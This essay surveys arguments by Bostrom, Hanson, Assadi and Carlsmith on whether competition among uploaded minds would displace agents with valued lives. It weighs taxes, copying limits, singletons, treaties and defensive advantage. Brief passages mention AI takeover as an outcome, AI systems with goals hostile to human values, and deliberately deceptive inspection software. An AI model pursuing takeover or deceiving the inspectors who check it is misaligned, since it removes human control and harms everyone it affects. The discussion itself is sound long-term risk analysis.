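If competition favours fitness-maximizers by default, Bostrom saw only two ways to stop them from taking over. People could prevent them from arising or change the conditions that help them spread. It wouldn't be enough for most people to choose music and friendship.

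Preventing the emergence of fitness-maximizers would mean controlling how minds change both during and after copying. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly reliable, and engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's controls so that nearly any random change would destroy it. Changes after copying are harder to control, because minds learn, grow up and combine purchased modules. To rule out every change that might produce a fitness-maximizer, a society might have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and any reorganisation of its institutions. Bostrom thought such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

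It would also come too late, because some people alive today would probably behave as fitness-maximizers once uploaded. They would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way for that to happen. Screening them out before uploading would have to be almost flawless. If one person in a thousand were a fitness-maximizer, a test that caught 99.99 per cent of them would still miss about 800 in a population of eight billion, and with free copying they could soon become a majority.

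Bostrom therefore treated prevention as only a supplement to other measures. For example, it might make sense to outlaw powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values, because the harm would be clear and the ban would require fairly little sacrifice.

### Changing what counts as fit

The other remedy is to change the surroundings on which fitness depends, including laws and other people's attitudes. Bostrom said it would be misleading to call this helping the weak, since every society already affects who counts as strong. In an emulation economy, for example, courts could refuse to enforce the debts that finance copying, so emulations who copied themselves freely would lose much of their advantage.

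The crudest policy would be to ban outsourcing and other ways of life that displace eudaemonic agents. That would be expensive, because outsourcing may be the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their own abilities and interests. Firms would then still outsource the tasks where they gained most from doing so, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

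The earlier example of two groups with equal wealth shows how this could work. Without a tax, the fitness-maximizers' wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and the eudaemonic agents' by 8 per cent. If the government takes a tenth of the fitness-maximizers' income and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, who save it, both groups' wealth grows by 9 per cent a year and neither group displaces the other.

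Bostrom didn't say how the government would recognise the people it meant to subsidise. A fitness-maximizer would write poems if poems earned a subsidy, and would make them as short as the rules allowed. Inspectors might be able to distinguish it from an emulation that enjoys writing poems by examining their minds. Without such inspections, the subsidy could preserve the activities without the enjoyment it was supposed to protect.

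A limit on copying would address low wages more directly. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, a commenter who appears to be Hanson agreed that universal abundance is possible only if people coordinate to strongly restrict population growth, and added that this means abundance for those who already exist and "the worse poverty possible" for those who never will. Someone who thinks an extra worthwhile life makes the world better has a reason to oppose such a limit, even if it would make every existing worker richer.

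A limit on copying wouldn't protect leisure by itself. If the government sold a fixed number of copying permits to the highest bidders, the most profitable workers would buy them. Wages might stay high, but each time an emulation with hobbies retired, a copy of someone without any could take her place. The government would also need to reserve a share of the permits for emulations with hobbies and other eudaemonic agents.

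### Why a free market might not be enough

People who love music can pay for it without a subsidy, and nobody today taxes investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves. Bostrom gave three reasons why such private spending might not be enough to protect eudaemonic agents.

Powerful fitness-maximizers might steal property by seizing it in a coup, taking it in a series of small attacks, or persuading governments to pass unfair laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected them to lose more than they gained because they would be less productive.

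Values might also drift. Some eudaemonic agents would lose their interests over time or have descendants who didn't share them, and the group would shrink unless at least as many fitness-maximizers became eudaemonic. Suppose 1 per cent of the group's wealth passes to fitness-maximizers in each 25-year generation and none comes back. The group would lose half its wealth after 69 generations. Emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would reach that point in about 21 months, which could fall within the year or two that Hanson expects the era to last.

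The remaining problem is free-riding. A million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, yet each might spend her money on something else because her own contribution would make almost no difference. If a $1 billion fund would guarantee the agents' survival, and each person would willingly pay $5,000 for that guarantee, they could have it for $1,000 each. But anyone who kept her $1,000 would get nearly the same result, and if everyone reasoned this way, the fund would stay empty.

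Free-riding is the least worrying of these problems while people enjoy eudaemonic lives themselves, because they sustain that way of life by living it. It becomes serious once survival depends on sacrifices for strangers in the far future. Drift is harder to dismiss because it can happen without crime or selfishness.

### The argument for a singleton

A government that solved these problems within its own borders would still face competition from abroad. In the tax example, the whole country grows by 9 per cent a year, while a neighbour that starts with equal wealth and consists only of fitness-maximizers grows by 10 per cent. After a century the protective country owns about 29 per cent of their combined wealth, and after five centuries about 1 per cent.

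Bostrom concluded that selection would start again between countries. A country that subsidised eudaemonic life would become marginal, disappear, or repeal its policy to keep up. Only a singleton could maintain the subsidy indefinitely, because it would have no outside rivals. His argument assumes that competition would be harmful by default, but he said nobody knows whether it would be.

Countries today often keep policies that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi notes that some governments restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules could help their economies. He suspects that technology now changes too fast for selection to act against such policies, but that selection might do so if progress slowed. Bostrom's argument is therefore more convincing for the distant future than for the next few decades, unless emulations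 live and copy themselves so quickly that selection takes effect sooner.

A singleton need not control everyday life. Bostrom's examples included a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, and a shared moral code that people enforced themselves. A singleton could allow experiments because it could still intervene if one became dangerous.

Space would be harder to govern. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could send out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and pass that desire on to their descendants. It could postpone colonisation until it could check this reliably. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier doubts that minds can be kept from changing as they learn and grow. The singleton would have to keep only one desire stable, but a single failure in a distant galaxy could produce a rival.

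In 2004 Bostrom thought that lie detection, surveillance, deliberate diplomacy or a series of disasters might help a singleton to form. He also saw a long historical trend towards larger political units. *Superintelligence* discusses whether a singleton might still form after a multipolar transition to machine intelligence. A second transition, from emulations to more advanced AI, could give one power a decisive lead. Groups of copies loyal to a common goal could outgrow ordinary organisations, or the competing powers could unite by treaty. An emulation economy might therefore be only a stage before a singleton, but a singleton that formed late might be run by minds that competition had already changed.

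### The risk of a permanent tyranny

Bostrom conceded that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime, which would also be an existential catastrophe. He therefore left open which policies make sense now, even if only a singleton could prevent the evolutionary disaster.

Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its elite would have no outside society to show them a better way of life was possible. The state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, so it could refuse all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime. Assadi also reports Hanson's worry that a world government might decay, as old organisations and legal systems tend to, because no competitor would force it to perform well.

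How much risk of a permanent tyranny to accept depends on how likely the competitive disaster is. Suppose a singleton would remove the danger from competition but had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If both outcomes were equally bad, the singleton would be worth the risk only if the chance of the competitive disaster were above 10 per cent. Bostrom doesn't estimate that chance, so his argument doesn't settle the choice. Alexander expects the disaster if emulations arrive and compete freely, so in that situation he has a much stronger reason to risk a singleton.

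### Families of copies as citizens

The *Superintelligence 18* discussion describes a more decentralised proposal, which treats an original and all her copies as one family, or "citizen unit". Each unit would have a fixed number of votes and a basic income, perhaps a constant fraction of the economy, however many members it had. It would have to support its own copies, so it could afford more only if they earned more than they cost or the other members agreed to live on less.

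This avoids the bankruptcy that Bostrom predicted for a guaranteed income, because a family can't increase its share by copying its members. If a thousand families split a tenth of total output equally, each would receive a ten-thousandth of the total, whether it had one member or a million. A family of painters who never copied themselves would keep that share as the economy grew, so the proposal is another way of changing which traits selection favors.

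But copies become less alike over time, and some families might have children who were not copies. If these members could leave and found new families with their own votes and incomes, people would compete to multiply families instead. The proposer suggested a yearly quota that would let the number of families grow only as fast as the economy. Members who wanted to leave but found no place could stay where they were, or run very slowly until a place became available.

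The quota would protect each family's income but not each person's. Suppose there are a thousand families and each can afford a thousand members at subsistence. If 990 of them keep only ten members, those people live on a hundred times subsistence. If the other ten families make as many copies as they can afford, they contain 10,000 people, slightly more than the 9,900 in the rest. Most people would then live at subsistence, although 99 per cent of families were rich.

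That participant also asked how less efficient families would defend their share against military or political attacks, hacking, or persuasion by rivals who devoted more of their resources to competing. The proposer answered that he or she was assuming a monopoly of power that enforced the law between families. The participant replied that this assumption makes any system feasible, and that explaining where the monopoly comes from leads "back to a singleton scenario".

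The reply is correct about enforcement, though one country could run such a system within its own borders. That country would then face Bostrom's problem of faster-growing neighbours. If the whole world adopted the system, the power enforcing the rules could still be quite limited, and each family could govern itself. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes arrangements this loose, so the proposal may be better understood as a design for a mild singleton than as an alternative to one.

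### World government, treaties or strong defences

Assadi examines three conditions that could stop competition from producing an outcome almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could ban profitable but harmful practices. Strong coordination between independent powers could do the same without a central authority. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors.

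He finds evidence for and against a world government forming. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but life has developed from single cells to animal societies, and human groups have grown from small bands to superpowers, so a world state might seem like the next step. One could form by agreement, perhaps out of existing international institutions, or by conquest after one country outgrew the others. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 to 15 per cent after the industrial revolution began there, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 to 95 per cent. Even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth will support life, so competition could still shape most of the future.

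Assadi illustrates coordination without a central power with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's account of the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s they divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. Everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have similarly coordinated on a larger scale to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

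An agreement to limit copying would be harder to police, since a hidden data centre could hold a great many workers. Rivals often fail to reach agreements because they don't know each other's real strength or can't trust each other to keep a promise. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detectors could help rivals learn each other's strength. To make promises credible, countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

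A party might use a jointly built machine to cheat. A 2015 programming contest asked for harmless-looking nuclear inspection software that would secretly accept fake warheads as real. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. Future technology might help liars more than inspectors, and Assadi therefore doubts the common view that advanced AI systems would cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code.

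Strong defences are the condition that differs most from Bostrom's proposal, because they could work in a divided world. Before ships could reach remote islands, some hunter-gatherers, perhaps including the people of the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life without competing with farmers. Distance might eventually protect societies in space too. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will completely separate groups of galaxies.

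Assadi then turns the three conditions into a minimum probability. If nothing else could prevent an unchosen future, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If each of the three conditions has a 50 per cent chance of arising when the earlier ones don't, the chance of an unchosen future is at least 12.5 per cent. Each condition would need a chance of about 80 per cent to bring this minimum below 1 per cent. The probability could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. These figures also leave out extinction and AI takeover. If either had a 20 per cent chance of happening first, the 12.5 per cent would fall to 10 per cent.

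An unchosen future could still be good, so its probability is not the probability of a catastrophe. Even if such a future is likely, people may be unable to do much about it. Assadi points out that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, we should doubt that we can stop it by making good decisions. He suggests that promoting coordination between countries may be more promising than promoting a world government, since it carries less risk of tyranny.

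### Whether good values can copy a winning strategy

In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith separated two problems that he thought *Meditations on Moloch* had not distinguished clearly enough. An arms race is an example of the first. Both sides may spend heavily on weapons and end up no safer. Both would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to negotiate, and Carlsmith was optimistic that better technology would help them do so. He worried more about the second problem, where good values are a disadvantage in themselves.

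People with good values might not be outcompeted if they can do whatever their rivals do. This is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An agent who wants to create happy minds and one who wants to make paperclips could gather resources in exactly the same way, and differ only in how they used them at the end.

An emulation who loved music could try this by working without a break, saving everything and returning to music once she was safe. Until then, her life would be hard to distinguish from a fitness-maximizer's. In the tax-free version of the earlier example, people like her would still hold half of the wealth after a century, instead of 14 per cent. But the plan would work only if a safe time arrived and she still loved music then.

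The strategy may also fail against what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values. A locust wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so it might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A music lover couldn't do the same without destroying the resources she hoped to use for music. A paperclip-maker would agree to stop such waste because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but a locust would gain nothing from the agreement. Fitness-maximizing emulations could be similar on a smaller scale. Workers who had no use for free time, for example, would gain nothing from a treaty giving every worker one free day a week.

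Agents with good values might also compete less well if they refuse to lie or steal, spend resources protecting frail biological humans, or take time to consider whether they are doing the right thing. Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from agents with locust-like values. This could mean forbidding anyone to create such agents, or limiting reproduction, weapons and the settlement of space. He found these measures frightening, and compared them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He also acknowledged that a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds, since it might contain considerable variety.

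A commenter on the published transcript thought the danger was smaller, and gave about an 80 per cent chance that defence will have the advantage in space, because attackers would have to travel a long way and whoever reached a resource first could guard it with little effort. On that view, leaving locusts entirely unrestrained would lose only about 20 per cent of the expected value of the future.

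The estimate assumes that locusts would do no serious damage if defence had the advantage and would destroy nearly everything if it didn't. The first assumption is doubtful, because agents who sacrifice everything for speed might reach many galaxies first, and strong defences would then protect their claims. If they took half of all resources, the expected loss would rise from 20 to 60 per cent. The commenter separately put the chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a physical process that could destroy everything in its path, at around 40 per cent.

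Strong defences in space would do little for most workers in an emulation economy on Earth. The defences would protect the owners of the data centres, but emulations who rented their hardware would still have to earn the rent.
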